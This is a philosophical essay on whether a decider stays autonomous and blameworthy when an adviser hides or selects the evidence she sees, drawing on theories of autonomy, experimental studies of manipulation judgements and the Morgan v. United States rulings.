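Taylor defends what he calls the Revisionary View, on which neither ignorance nor false belief in itself reduces a person's autonomy. He points out that Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible prohibits them, while Catholics accept transfusions because they believe it doesn't. At least one group is mistaken and would decide differently if it knew the truth, but members of both seem to decide for themselves.

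Taylor's main argument is about Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, has only ever seen raccoons in Disney cartoons, and thinks they are a few inches long. When he meets ordinary raccoons in America, their size frightens him and he calls the police to report monsters. He would not have called if he had known they were normal, so on the Standard View he did not fully govern his decision. Taylor objects that Seamus's belief is false because of the size of raccoons, and that whether he directed himself depends on facts about him, not facts about raccoons.

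This argument is weaker than it looks. Taylor thinks that some facts about the outside world matter, including facts about other people's intentions, provided those facts make essential reference to the person's own mental states. The fact that Seamus has a false belief refers to his mental states, even though it also refers to raccoons. A defender of the Standard View can therefore say that this fact meets Taylor's requirement. The example still has some force, because Seamus does seem to be running his own life, though on bad information.

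Taylor also argues that the Standard View makes autonomy too hard to achieve, because the existence of a better option can be a deal-breaker. If someone agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom she would prefer, is also willing, then on the Standard View she did not fully govern her decision. An agency head who could approve only one product would likewise lose control of her decision if there were a better product she had never heard of, which is hard to believe. But a defender of the view could count only facts about the chosen option as deal-breakers, as Taylor does when he discusses consent.

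### Three physicians

Taylor thinks deception compromises autonomy because it lets someone else direct the decision. He illustrates this with examples of three physicians. In each example, a patient with high blood pressure who would refuse any drug with sexual side effects takes one that has them.

| Physician | What she knows | Why the patient is misinformed | Who directs the decision, on Taylor's view |
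|---|---|---|---|
| A | The drug has the side effects | She tells him it doesn't, because she thinks he must have treatment | The physician |
| B | She wrongly believes it has no such effects | She tells him what she believes | The patient |
| C | The drug has the side effects | She gives him someone else's incomplete list and is too lazy to correct it | The patient |

All three patients believe the same false thing and decide for the same reasons. Physicians A and C both know the truth and fail to share it, but C doesn't care whether her patient takes the drug. If the patients asked directly about sexual side effects, A would lie and C would tell the truth. Taylor concludes that one person takes over another's decision when she intends to control what he decides and he decides as he does because of what she did to carry out that intention.

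On Taylor's view, the partisan adviser therefore took over the agency head's decision. The sincere adviser did too, and his wish to help makes no difference, since physician A was also trying to help. The careless adviser did not, because he was not trying to get any decision from her. Like physician B, he did not know the truth, and like physician C, he was lazy. If he had read the bad reports and left them out only because scanning them was a nuisance, he would be almost exactly like C, and the decision would still be the agency head's. So the purpose behind an omission can determine whether she governed her decision, even when her reports, beliefs and reasoning are the same.

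Some philosophers take a similar approach to moral responsibility. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. These views have trouble with cases where a natural event changes a person just as a manipulator would. In one example, psychologists replace a kind woman's values with a killer's while she sleeps, and she murders a neighbour the next day. If she isn't responsible because of what the psychologists did, it is hard to see why she would be responsible if a freak natural event had changed her in the same way.

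At the agency, the equivalent of a natural force would be seven reports falling behind a filing cabinet. This accident would hide some facts from the decider but would not change what she values or how she thinks, so it is less strange to say that she is still in charge. Taylor's distinction between accident and design is therefore easier to accept for missing evidence than for altered values.

The partisan adviser sent three reports to get an approval, and the agency head approved because of them. This meets both of Taylor's conditions, so he took over her decision, even though eight of the ten trials were favourable and she would have made the same decision with the full record. Defenders of the Standard View would say that she governed it, because he hid no deal-breaker. The full record is a good reason to let the approval stand, but on Taylor's view it does not show that she made the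 decision herself.

### Open influence

Taylor's conditions are harder to apply when the adviser announces his rule. If the agency head discounts the three reports because of the announcement, she refuses, his plan fails, and the refusal is her own. But if she understands the rule and still averages only the results in front of her, as many of Enke's participants did, she approves because of what he did to get her approval. Both conditions then seem to hold despite the announcement.

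They also seem to hold for the prosecutor, who designs an investigation to win convictions and gets them because of what it finds. They might even hold for an honest advocate who sends all ten reports on a good product because he wants her to approve it. If wanting a particular decision and successfully arguing for it were enough to take control of it, nobody could be persuaded of anything without losing control of the decision.

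Intending to control a decision must therefore mean more than wanting a particular result. Taylor distinguishes deciding what a patient will do from recommending it, and illustrates the difference by asking how each physician would answer a direct question. By that standard, the prosecutor does not control the judge, because he has to report everything he finds and she knows how he looked for it. The announced adviser doesn't control the agency head either if he would admit, when asked, that he was holding back unfavourable reports. If he would lie, his announcement is a weaker defence.

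On this reading, both the judge and the agency head still govern their decisions. However, the prosecutor has arranged for honest answers to produce twice as many convictions as there would be if the judge knew the truth. Every patient in Taylor's physician examples has a false belief, so the examples do not show how much control someone can have over a person with no false beliefs.

The overworked official from the previous section asked to see only the reasons to approve, so she also knows that what her adviser sends is selected. Rosamond Rhodes argued, in a passage that Taylor quotes, that someone who chooses to remain ignorant of relevant information leaves the result to chance and follows "a path without autonomy". Weimer disagrees, and thinks that if King George had good reports and neglected to read them, he would still have had the opportunity to rule autonomously. On Taylor's view,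 whether the official governed the agency would depend on how the adviser used her instruction. If he sent her the reasons to approve each product and did not care what she did with them, she governed the agency, though badly. If he used her instruction to get approval for products he favoured, he was governing it through her.

### Consent and self-government

Taylor argues that consent requires more information than self-government does, so he does not conclude that doctors may leave their patients uninformed. One of his examples is a patient whose religion forbids intentionally breaking human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy because she thinks it involves only a tube down her throat. Her doctor explains the advantages and disadvantages but doesn't know that she has misunderstood. When she wakes and discovers the incision, she can rightly say that she never consented to it. But nobody else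 directed her decision, so Taylor thinks she was autonomous when she tried to consent.

Taylor attributes the difference to what consent and decisions each depend on. A person's consent to an event is conditional on the world being a certain way, and it fails if the world is not that way. When she makes a decision, she directs herself to try to do something, and she has still directed herself even if the attempt fails. Similarly, someone who says the wrong words at her wedding may fail to get married, although she was autonomous in trying to.

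Conversely, a person can consent without deciding autonomously. Suppose Jenny falsely tells a man that Jack is unavailable, and he agrees to date Jill as a result. Taylor thinks he does consent to dating Jill, because he is not mistaken about her or about the date. But Jenny directed his decision, so his consent is not autonomous. Taylor thinks health policy should aim for both consent and autonomy.

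An official's approval is like consent in that it permits someone else to do something. If approval required as much information as consent does, the careless adviser's packet would invalidate it even though the agency head governed her decision. The five bad trials are part of the product's history, just as Stalin's ownership is part of the skis' history, and Taylor holds that ignorance of that kind of deal-breaker invalidates consent. But an approval is an official act, and it may have legal force despite the official's mistake (see "Whether the approval carries authority").

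### What she would think on learning of the selection

If the agency head finds the other seven reports a week later, she will probably want to withdraw her approval. This doesn't show that somebody else made the decision, since people often reverse decisions that were plainly their own.

On Harry Frankfurt's theory, the decision was hers because she did not object to the motive behind it, and it makes no difference whether the adviser was partisan or careless. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Frankfurt said that even in coercion, the harm to autonomy does not essentially come from being subject to another person's will.

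John Christman's test gives more weight to the past. In the version he defended in the early 1990s, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development, and would not have resisted if she had paid attention to how it was developing. She must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing can interfere with her ability to reflect.

The agency head would certainly have resisted if she had watched the partisan adviser remove seven reports. But she would also have resisted if she had watched the careless adviser take the top three reports from the folder without opening the rest. Christman's test therefore has the same result in both cases, as the Standard View does. This result depends on counting how the reports reached her desk as part of the development of her desire. If that development includes only her own thinking, she had nothing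 to resist.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman acknowledged two problems with the test. Accidental and irrelevant factors could affect how a person would react in a hypothetical situation. People can also feel differently about a trait than about how they acquired it. A pianist might love being able to play but hate his teacher's methods.

The second problem arises at the agency when eight of the ten trials were favourable. The agency head would object to the selection but stand by her approval. On Christman's original test, her approval would not have been autonomous, because she would have resisted the process. Weimer explains that Christman changed the test in 2007, so that what matters is whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude itself after reflecting on an adequate description of its history. On this version, her approval seems to be autonomous.

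The revised test is harder to apply when only five trials were favourable. An unwilling addict is alienated from a craving he still has, but once the agency head has read all ten reports, she no longer wants to approve the product, so she has no desire left to be alienated from. She might say "I got that wrong" or "he got that past me", and only the second suggests that the decision was not hers. Which one she says might depend on whether she thinks her adviser was careless or partisan, or on something irrelevant, such as whether the product turned out well.

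Dworkin dealt with hidden selection more directly in an earlier theory, from 1976, which required that decisions not result from "manipulation, deception, the withholding of relevant information, and so on". The partisan and sincere advisers clearly withheld relevant information. It is less clear whether the careless adviser withheld reports that he had never read. The theory therefore leaves open whether the problem is that information was missing or that somebody kept it back.

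### Which cause the approval depends on

Sourcehood means being the origin of an action in the sense that moral responsibility requires. In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a way to identify the source by comparing an action's causes. Tierney and Glick describe and criticise the proposal in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*.

Deery and Nahmias were responding to an argument about two imaginary men who live identical lives in a universe where earlier events determine everything. Danny, who was conceived in the usual way, finds a wallet when he is thirty and decides to keep the money. Manny does the same, but a goddess called Diana created him for that purpose. She knew enough about the future to assemble his first cell so that he would commit the theft thirty years later. Some philosophers argue that if Manny isn't responsible, Danny can't be either, since factors beyond their control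 determined what both men did.

Deery and Nahmias reply that Danny is the source of his theft but Manny is not the source of his. They hold that one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second, and that an action's source is the cause with the most robust connection to it. A connection is more robust if it lets us predict what happens under a wider range of changes to the cause, and if it holds under a wider range of background conditions. The sudden appearance of a police officer would have stopped Danny, so the connection between his decision and the theft is not perfectly robust, but no other cause has a more robust connection to the theft. In Manny's case, Diana's plan has a more robust connection to the theft than his decision does, because she would have taken the officer into account.

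Under hidden selection, the outcome depends far more on what the adviser wants than on whether the product works, as the approval rates in "Working out what the selection changed" show. But Deery and Nahmias would compare the adviser's influence with the agency head's, and the outcome depends on her too. If she raised her standard to 90%, he would get his approval only 40% of the time, and if she called the laboratory, he might not get it at all. So he can't guarantee an approval as Diana can guarantee a theft. According to Tierney and Glick, Deery and Nahmias say that if the manipulator's decision does not have the most robust connection with the action, the person who acted is the source. They also allow two people to be joint sources, which may best describe the agency head and the partisan adviser.

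Tierney and Glick object that the two kinds of robustness can point to different people. They imagine a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. We can learn more about the murder from the assassin's decision, because he chooses the day and the method. But the boss's decision is connected with the murder under a wider range of conditions, since being hired gives the assassin an incentive to carry it out. Tierney and Glick argue that however we resolve this conflict, we will either hold the wrong people responsible or lose the reply to the argument about Danny and Manny.

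The agency case has the same conflict. The agency head can approve, refuse, postpone or attach conditions, so we can predict the outcome better from her decision than from her adviser's wishes. But suppose that just before she signs, she discovers that one of the three reports is a duplicate. With only two favourable trials, her confidence falls to 69% and she changes her mind. The adviser then sends another favourable report and gets the approval he wanted, so his plan still succeeds even though the discovery overturned her original decision.

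The test gives clearer results in two of the other variants. If the adviser announces his rule and the agency head allows for it, she refuses regardless of what he wants, so he is not the source. The careless adviser picks reports at random, so he has no plan that could adapt to her.

The prosecutor falls in between. If he had wanted acquittals, he could have skipped the investigation, and the judge would have acquitted everyone, so his aim makes a difference of 60 percentage points to the conviction rate. But the defendant's guilt makes a difference of 57 points, because the judge convicts all the guilty defendants and 43% of the innocent ones. When the adviser secretly selects the evidence, his aim makes a difference of 91 points and the truth makes a difference of 16. The prosecutor strongly influences the judge, but her verdicts depend on the truth much more than the agency head's approvals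 do.

Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, later argued that even a deterministic universe need not be perfectly predictable, which makes Diana's foresight less plausible. The adviser does not need such foresight, because he only has to know the agency head's standard and that she will trust him.

### Having the final say

*How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch, 2023) divides autonomy into two values. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over what happens. *Non-alienation* means that a person's life follows her own deep commitments. Someone who breaks his diet for a fancy dessert has the final say but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, his life follows his commitments more closely, but he no longer has the final say.

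A nudge may leave both values intact. If an employer makes a sensible pension plan the default, employees can still opt out, and most of them probably want to save. Yet Enoch thinks that nudging falls short of respecting their autonomy. In his example, a man who knows that his partner is more likely to agree to things after a good meal waits until after dinner to suggest his favourite holiday. The man has not forced or deceived her, but a relationship in which almost every decision happened this way would clearly be missing something.

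Enoch argues that full autonomy requires both sovereignty and non-alienation, connected in the right way, and that nudging breaks the connection. He compares this with theories of knowledge on which a person knows something only if she got it right through her own ability, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

Enoch's account explains what may be missing from the agency head's decision when eight of the ten trials were favourable. She had the final say, and she approved a well-supported product, as she was committed to doing. But her adviser would have sent the same three reports if the other seven trials had gone badly. Her decision met her standard because the record happened to be good, not because she had applied the standard to it. In the original case, her decision also went against her commitments, since the product did not meet her standard. Enoch thinks autonomy comes in degrees, so he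 can say she lost some of it in both cases without saying that either decision became the adviser's.

The careless adviser is a problem for this explanation too. If he happened to pick three favourable reports from a good record, the agency head's success was also partly luck, even though nobody had interfered with her. A theory of knowledge can treat all luck alike, but people who object to nudging usually object to what somebody else is doing, and Enoch's comparison does not by itself explain why the other person's involvement matters.

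### Minds, facts and other people's purposes

The table shows, for several of these views, whether the agency head governed her approval. The last column covers the case where her adviser hid seven reports but the full record would have supported her decision.

| View | Partisan, 5 of 10 favourable | Careless, 5 of 10 favourable | Partisan, 8 of 10 favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
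| Weimer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard View | No | No | Yes |
| Christman's original test | No | No | No |
| Taylor | No | Yes | No |
| Deery and Nahmias | Perhaps jointly | Yes | Perhaps jointly |
| Enoch | Less than fully | Probably less than fully | Less than fully |

Frankfurt thinks self-government depends on the state of the decider's own mind, and nothing was wrong with the agency head's mind at any point. *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism* (Carter 2020) describes a similar division over whether the autonomy of a person's attitudes depends entirely on her present mental structure. Weimer thinks autonomy depends partly on how people acquired their values, but that they don't need true information to act on those values autonomously. Defenders of the Standard View think self-government also depends on whether the decider's beliefs match the facts. Taylor thinks it depends on whether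 someone else is using her to pursue a purpose.

Some philosophers require both information and independence of an autonomous agent. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen stipulates that his imagined autonomous agent is reasonably good at finding out relevant facts, and he discusses separately what it takes for her to be free of controlling influences. Separating the two is helpful because being poorly informed and being under someone's control are different problems. According to *Taking the Self Out of Self-Rule*, it seems that one person can rule another only if he has a power she lacks. The partisan adviser had such a power, since he knew what was in the file and the decider did not, and he used it to get the decision he wanted. The careless adviser had the same file but did not use it to get a particular decision.

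If a decision is self-governed when the decider directs it and nobody else directs it through her, the agency head's approval in the partisan adviser's case fails the second condition, whether or not her ignorance matters. This is the best reason for thinking that selecting true evidence can take a decision away from someone who reasons perfectly well. The careless adviser's case depends on whether the agency head directed the decision herself. She chose the standard, applied it and signed the approval, and if her ignorance means that she did not direct the decision, nobody did.

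## Who answers for the decision

People often have to answer for decisions that somebody else directed, so the agency head may share responsibility for the decision even if the partisan adviser directed it. A soldier who carries out an order he knows to be criminal is responsible for what he does, although his commander chose it. A minister who lets a lobbyist run her department is to blame partly because she let him. More generally, John Martin Fischer thinks that when a manipulated person strikes us as not responsible, we are really noticing that she lacks autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require (described in De Marco and Cyr 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*).

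The agency head owes the public an explanation in all four variants, because giving one is part of her job. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she controlled and what she knew.

### Control, knowledge and culpable ignorance

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The person must have had the right kind of control over what she did, and she must have had some idea of what she was doing and what might result. The second condition has received less attention, according to Timpe (2018), but most philosophers accept it. As Peter van Inwagen observed, nobody seriously thinks we are to blame for every consequence of our actions.

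The agency head meets the control condition on most accounts. She was able to approve, refuse or wait, and she would have refused if she had seen the bad reports. Any excuse she has would be ignorance, because she knew she was approving a product but did not know that it had failed half its trials.

Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault. A driver who never has his brakes checked cannot defend himself by saying he didn't know they were worn out. To blame the agency head for her ignorance, a critic would have to show that she could have found out about the other trials, that she knew or should have known that not checking was risky, and that she had no good reason for not checking. The critic would also have to show that knowing about the trials would have changed her decision, which is easy in this case.

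"Knew or should have known" covers two standards. Under the stricter one, she is to blame only if it occurred to her that she ought to ask what was missing and she didn't, since it is hard to see how she could have avoided an omission that never crossed her mind. But this standard excuses an official who never thinks about missing evidence and blames one who wonders about it briefly and lets it go. Under the looser standard, she is to blame if someone in her position should have thought to ask. This suits officials better, because they know when they take the job that they will be deciding on other people's summaries, and they can make a habit of asking what is missing.

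### What a careful decider would have asked

A careful decider would have asked how many trials the laboratory ran and how many went well. A truthful answer would have brought her estimate to 50%, and she would have refused approval. She might also have asked how her adviser chose the three reports, and whether anything in the file counted against approval.

Approving without a question was reasonable only if she had very good grounds for trusting her adviser. In the original case, three trials picked at random are all favourable about 14% of the time, whereas an adviser who hides bad results can produce the same packet 91% of the time. Suppose she initially thought there was a 10% chance that he hid bad results, and otherwise expected three trials picked at random. The packet should have raised that probability to 42% and left her about 68% confident in the product, which is below her standard.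 Any initial probability above about 7% would also have left her below it.

She may have had such grounds. She could reasonably have put the chance below 7% if he had sent her complete files for ten years, but not if the reports were numbered 2, 5 and 9, or if he had been promoting the product around the office. The stakes matter too, because calling the laboratory is a small inconvenience compared with putting a bad product on the market.

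In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) makes a related point about a man who wears cologne on a date. If the cologne sways his date, she can't complain that he manipulated her, because she knew or should have known that people do such things on dates and could have taken precautions. Todd's point is about complaints rather than blame, but an official who deals with a known enthusiast has been similarly warned.

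She is still partly to blame because she didn't ask, but carelessness is less serious than knowingly approving a product that failed half its trials. Her blame also depends on what asking would have achieved. The careless adviser would presumably have opened the folder and told her. The partisan might have lied, so asking only him might not have saved the decision, although calling the laboratory would have. If she had asked him directly and he had lied, she would have a much better excuse.

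### Manipulated information and manipulated minds

In *Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness, Moral Responsibility, and Manipulation* (2004), the philosopher Todd R. Long argued that people can be morally responsible for what they do on the basis of manipulated information, even if they would not have done it without the manipulation. That paper dealt mainly with the metaphysical conditions of responsibility. In *Epistemic Conditions for Moral Responsibility and Information Manipulation* (2012), Long applied the knowledge conditions to the same kind of case.

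Long's claim is plausible if we consider a revenge killing. Suppose a man wants his rival dead, so he truthfully tells a third person that the rival murdered the woman this person loved. The third person could resist the desire for revenge but decides to kill the rival. He would not have killed without the information, and the man gave it to him so that he would, but neither fact excuses him. So the agency head cannot excuse herself just by saying that she would have refused if she had seen the full record.

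But the avenger knows he is killing someone, while the agency head does not know that the product failed half its trials. Long claims only that people *can* be responsible when they act on manipulated information. The agency head may still have an excuse if she had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The cases that dominate the literature on free will help little with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names only Todd's article and a 2014 chapter by Long as connecting them with everyday manipulation. In a well-known example by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason very selfishly, and he decides to kill a woman called White. Plum knows what he is doing, so if he isn't responsible, it must be because he lacks freedom. De Marco and Cyr say that the knowledge condition is not usually in question in these debates. At the agency,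 nobody interfered with the decider's reasoning, and the main question is whether the decider met the knowledge condition.

Todd also distinguishes manipulating someone from "being manipulative". Neuroscientists who control a man through a chip in his brain manipulate him as an engineer manipulates a machine, but they are not being manipulative in the way that a scheming friend is. The adviser is closer to the friend. He may be closer still to a man in a modified version of Joel Rudinow's example, who stands at a fork in the road and sends travellers for Pinsk to Minsk, perhaps because someone pays him for each car that arrives there. Todd thinks the man tricks these travellers but doesn't manipulate them, possibly because he needs no special knowledge of them. The partisan adviser does know the agency head's standard, so "manipulation" may be a better word for what he did. But that gives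 her no better excuse than the travellers have, since their free will is intact and they just don't know where the road goes.

Manipulation can also reduce blame without removing it. In one of Alfred Mele's cases, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks, and a manipulator gives him one extra urge to snack each day. He can resist these urges, but he gives in to about 5% of them. Carl still seems to bear some responsibility for those snacks. Montminy and Tinney, whose view De Marco and Cyr summarise, think Plum deserves less blame than an ordinary murderer because the manipulation made it harder for him to do the right thing. By the same reasoning, the agency head deserves less blame because her adviser made it much harder for her to get the decision right, at least until she thought of asking a question.

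### How people judge manipulated agents

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how ordinary people judge these cases. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks carefully, kills Mrs White and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Half read that a scientist, Dr Z, had secretly raised Bill from infancy to want her dead. The others read that Dr Z had planned this but never did it, and that Bill came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the second group, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the first.

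Sripada tested two possible explanations. The first was that people thought Bill's information was corrupted. Sripada suggests that the most realistic way to raise a killer would be to tell him only bad things about the victim and keep other opinions from him, which is a form of selection. The second was that people thought the killing did not reflect who Bill really was. In a statistical model, these two beliefs together accounted for 82% of the effect of manipulation on free-will judgements, and the remaining direct effect was not significant.

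This does not show that selected evidence makes people seem unfree. In one of the three statements about information, Bill had acted on false information and had no chance to learn the truth. In another, nobody had taught him why killing is wrong, and in the third, he did not know of non-violent alternatives. The agency head, by contrast, could have called the laboratory, and nobody had kept her from learning right from wrong.

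In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson accepts the general method but criticises the wording of the questions. One statement, meant to measure whether the killing reflected the real Bill, included the claim that he killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". People might agree with that because they thought Dr Z had caused the killing, whatever they thought about Bill's true self. Björnsson ran a new study with neutral wording, recruiting 361 people and analysing the answers of the 301 who passed two checks. Beliefs about information and about Bill's true self still explained part of the effect, but 43% of it was now direct.

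Björnsson proposes instead that people first conclude that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explain the killing, and that this makes them doubt both his free will and whether he truly wanted to kill. Models in which doubts about the true self come last fitted the data much better than Sripada's ordering, but statistical models of this kind can't prove which belief came first. Sripada had also run a second study with an added paragraph saying that Bill knew the truth about Mrs White and that his values permitted killing her. Free-will ratings rose but stayed closer to those for the original manipulated Bill than to those for the unmanipulated Bill. Because the paragraph both changed Bill's information and described his values, the study does not show how much the information mattered.

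Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the features of manipulation one at a time. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people, using six stories in which one person or thing leads another to cause a death. In one story, something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee, and he jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man called Cedric. Depending on the version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut, or a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill that makes the businessman want to kill.

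The table gives the average responsibility rating for the second person, such as the businessman, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each rating combines judgements about causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame.

| Experiment | What the researchers added to the first cause | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every feature of manipulation, including mind control | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Being human | 2.8 | 2.8 |
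| 3 | Acting intentionally | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Foreseeing the second person's action | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Intending the second person's action | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Intending the death | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 7 | Bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Ratings are comparable only within a row, because the second person acts by accident in experiment 2 but intends the death in experiments 1, 5, 6 and 7. The differences were statistically significant in the four experiments where the death was intended, though for experiment 5 this was after pooling these stories with ones in which the second person merely foresaw the death. People who intended the death were rated below the middle of the scale only in cases of bypassing, through drugs or subliminal signals.

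The smaller effects are less certain. Experiments 6 and 7 both included the version of the stories with every feature except bypassing, and its average rating was 4.9 in one and 5.4 in the other. The two groups read the same text, but their ratings differed by about as much as the effect in experiment 6.

Hidden selection most closely resembles this shared version. The manipulator changes the second person's surroundings, knowing how he will reason about them, but doesn't interfere with his reasoning. People still held the second person largely responsible, which suggests that most people would think the agency head had enough control. But the second person knew he was killing somebody, so the result doesn't indicate how people would judge the agency head's ignorance.

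Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, tested a difference much like the one between the partisan and careless advisers. They told 78 people about a government that destroyed its own country's food stores, after which hungry workers raided a village and killed people. The government did this to provoke the raid in one version and by accident in the other. Average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 4.4 when the government had planned the raid and 5.3 when it had not, even though the workers knew nothing about the plan. In a second study with 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but the workers attacked either the intended village or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.9 compared with 4.3). A further study traced the effect to people's sense that the government was controlling the workers.

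If these results carry over to the agency, the public will blame the decider less when her adviser was partisan than when he was careless, although she made the same mistake. Taylor would say that the partisan adviser directed her decision and the careless one did not. But it is not obvious that she should get less blame for this, since she had the same evidence and the same opportunity to ask in both cases.

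Surveys alone can't settle whether the public would be right. Even if everybody blamed the agency head less for falling for a deliberate trick, they could all be making the same mistake. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* explains, some philosophers think facts about how people judge have no bearing on what is right, while others think they can reveal when our judgements are unreliable. Surveys can be useful in this second way. Philosophers who argue from intuitions about manipulated agents need to know what causes those intuitions, and Sripada points out that people are bad at identifying the causes by introspection. Philosophers' own intuitions may also follow from their theories, as Björnsson notes.

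### Whether blame is a fixed sum

People might mistakenly treat blame as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the adviser deserves reduces the agency head's share. De Marco and Cyr report a similar suggestion about the free-will cases, that we see how bad the manipulator is and wrongly infer that his victim is innocent. Some philosophers reply that many people would also doubt someone's responsibility if a freak natural event had changed their values, so the manipulator's guilt can't be the whole explanation.

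Blame depends on what each person did, knew and intended, and bringing in another wrongdoer does not change those things. If blame were a fixed sum to be divided, a murderer could halve his guilt by finding an accomplice, and each member of a ten-person board that knowingly approved a dangerous product would be only a tenth as guilty as an official who did it alone. Compensation often does work like a fixed sum, since what one person pays for a loss another need not (see "How courts treat a decision made on someone else's selection").

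Blomberg argues that someone who intentionally causes another person's free and intentional action, by creating the conditions for it, can be fully, though not necessarily solely, blameworthy for it. Joel Feinberg insisted that guilt can't be vicarious, and Blomberg accepts that one person's blame can't rest directly on another's bad attitudes. Both people can still be fully to blame. The man who told the avenger about the murder is guilty because he wanted his rival dead and arranged his death, and the avenger is guilty because he chose to kill.

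The experiments fit this view fairly well. In the second study by Phillips and Shaw, the workers received less blame when they attacked the intended village, but the government's blame hardly changed (6.0 and 6.1), so blame had not shifted from the workers to the government. In the version that Murray and Lombrozo used twice, the manipulator and the killer both scored well above the middle of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo also found some mutual discounting. In three of their experiments, people held the first person less responsible when the second had more of a mind of his own or worse intentions, even though the second could not have influenced what the first did. People therefore seem to trade blame off to some extent, but they don't treat it as a fixed total to be divided.

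The adviser can still reduce the agency head's blame by hiding evidence, because this leaves her ignorant and makes the right decision harder. She would have the same excuse if the reports had fallen behind a cabinet. Then there might be no one to blame, because the total blame for a harm can be too little to match it, just as it can be more than one person could deserve. Philosophers have a similar worry about decisions people make with machines (see "When an AI system selects the evidence").

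### Verdicts on the four variants

These verdicts assume that the product did harm and that only five of the ten trials were favourable.

| Variant | Adviser | Agency head |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Fully to blame for the approval | Excused, unless she had reason to ask |
| Sincere | To blame for the approval, but somewhat less | Excused, unless she had reason to ask |
| Careless | To blame for negligence | Excused, unless she had reason to ask |
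| Announced | Fully to blame if he counted on her not allowing for the rule | Fully to blame if she approves without the rest of the file |

The partisan adviser knew what the trials showed, wanted the approval anyway and arranged it. Any carelessness on the agency head's part does not lessen the adviser's guilt, just as an unlocked door does not lessen a thief's. The sincere adviser did not knowingly promote a bad product, which counts in his favour. But he had read the unfavourable reports, so he can't plead ignorance of them, and he risked the public's interests on his own judgement without telling the agency head, whose job it was to decide.

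Neither the careless adviser nor the decider checked, so any fault of hers is the same kind as his. His is probably worse, because reading the folder was his job and she was entitled to assume he had done it. But if she had reason to ask, not asking mattered more than it did with the partisan, because she could have got an honest answer.

In the announced variant, the agency head can't claim she didn't know about the selection. If she understands the rule and averages the three results anyway, she makes a common mistake, one that might be met with some sympathy if a member of the public made it. But an official whose job is to judge evidence should either allow for the rule or ask for the file. If the adviser announced his rule expecting her to make this mistake, and refused to hand over the other reports, both could be fully to blame for the same approval.

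The overworked official who told her staff to send only the reasons to approve has even less of an excuse. She chose to be ignorant, and she knew what kind of evidence she was excluding. Even if an adviser used her instruction to govern the agency through her, she gave him the means and would have to answer for every approval.

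## How courts treat a decision made on someone else's selection

Judges have to decide whether an official who relied on a summary did what the law required of her, and whether an employer is liable when an honest manager acts on a dishonest report. They rarely have to decide whether a decision was autonomous. In challenges to official decisions, they mostly ask what the decider failed to consider, while in employment cases they pay more attention to why somebody gave the decider the information.

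### An official who had not read the evidence

The best-known American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had cut the maximum commissions that agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, and an Acting Secretary heard the lawyers' arguments. The Secretary then signed findings stating that he had carefully considered the entire record. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from private conversations with his staff.

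The trial court struck out these allegations, so nobody had established whether they were true. The Supreme Court held that the order would be void if they were, and sent the case back. Chief Justice Hughes explained that courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume that he has examined the evidence and reached his own conclusions from it, so an official who has not done so has no claim to that deference. "The one who decides must hear", Hughes wrote. The Secretary's statement that he had considered the record did not settle the matter, because otherwise officials could escape the requirement by asserting that they had met it.

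Hughes allowed an examiner to take the testimony and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, provided that the Secretary considered and appraised "the evidence which justifies" his findings. He also wrote that an official must not exclude facts that ought to be considered. Without that second requirement, the partisan adviser could supply only his three favourable reports, since they do seem to justify an approval. An assistant may therefore shorten the evidence, but it is hard to see how he could be allowed to remove one side of it.

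If the Assistant Secretary had heard the arguments and made the order himself, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the job to him. But the Secretary could not sign findings based on evidence that only other people had considered. Similarly, the agency head might be allowed to delegate the whole decision to her adviser, but that would not entitle her to make the decision herself when only he had considered the evidence.

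The ruling applies to proceedings that resemble a trial, which Hughes contrasted with ordinary executive action. Whether it would apply to a product approval depends on what the law requires before the agency can grant it.

### Asking the decider what she read

The agencies won again in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), where the U.S. Supreme Court declared the order void because they had not had a full hearing. The Secretary then reopened the proceedings and set rates for 1933 to 1937 at the same level as before. More than half a million dollars depended on his decision, because the trial court had been holding the difference between the old and new rates. When the agencies challenged the second order, the trial court let their lawyers question the Secretary about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The lawyers emphasised that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one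 of his officials raised points in the agencies' favour.

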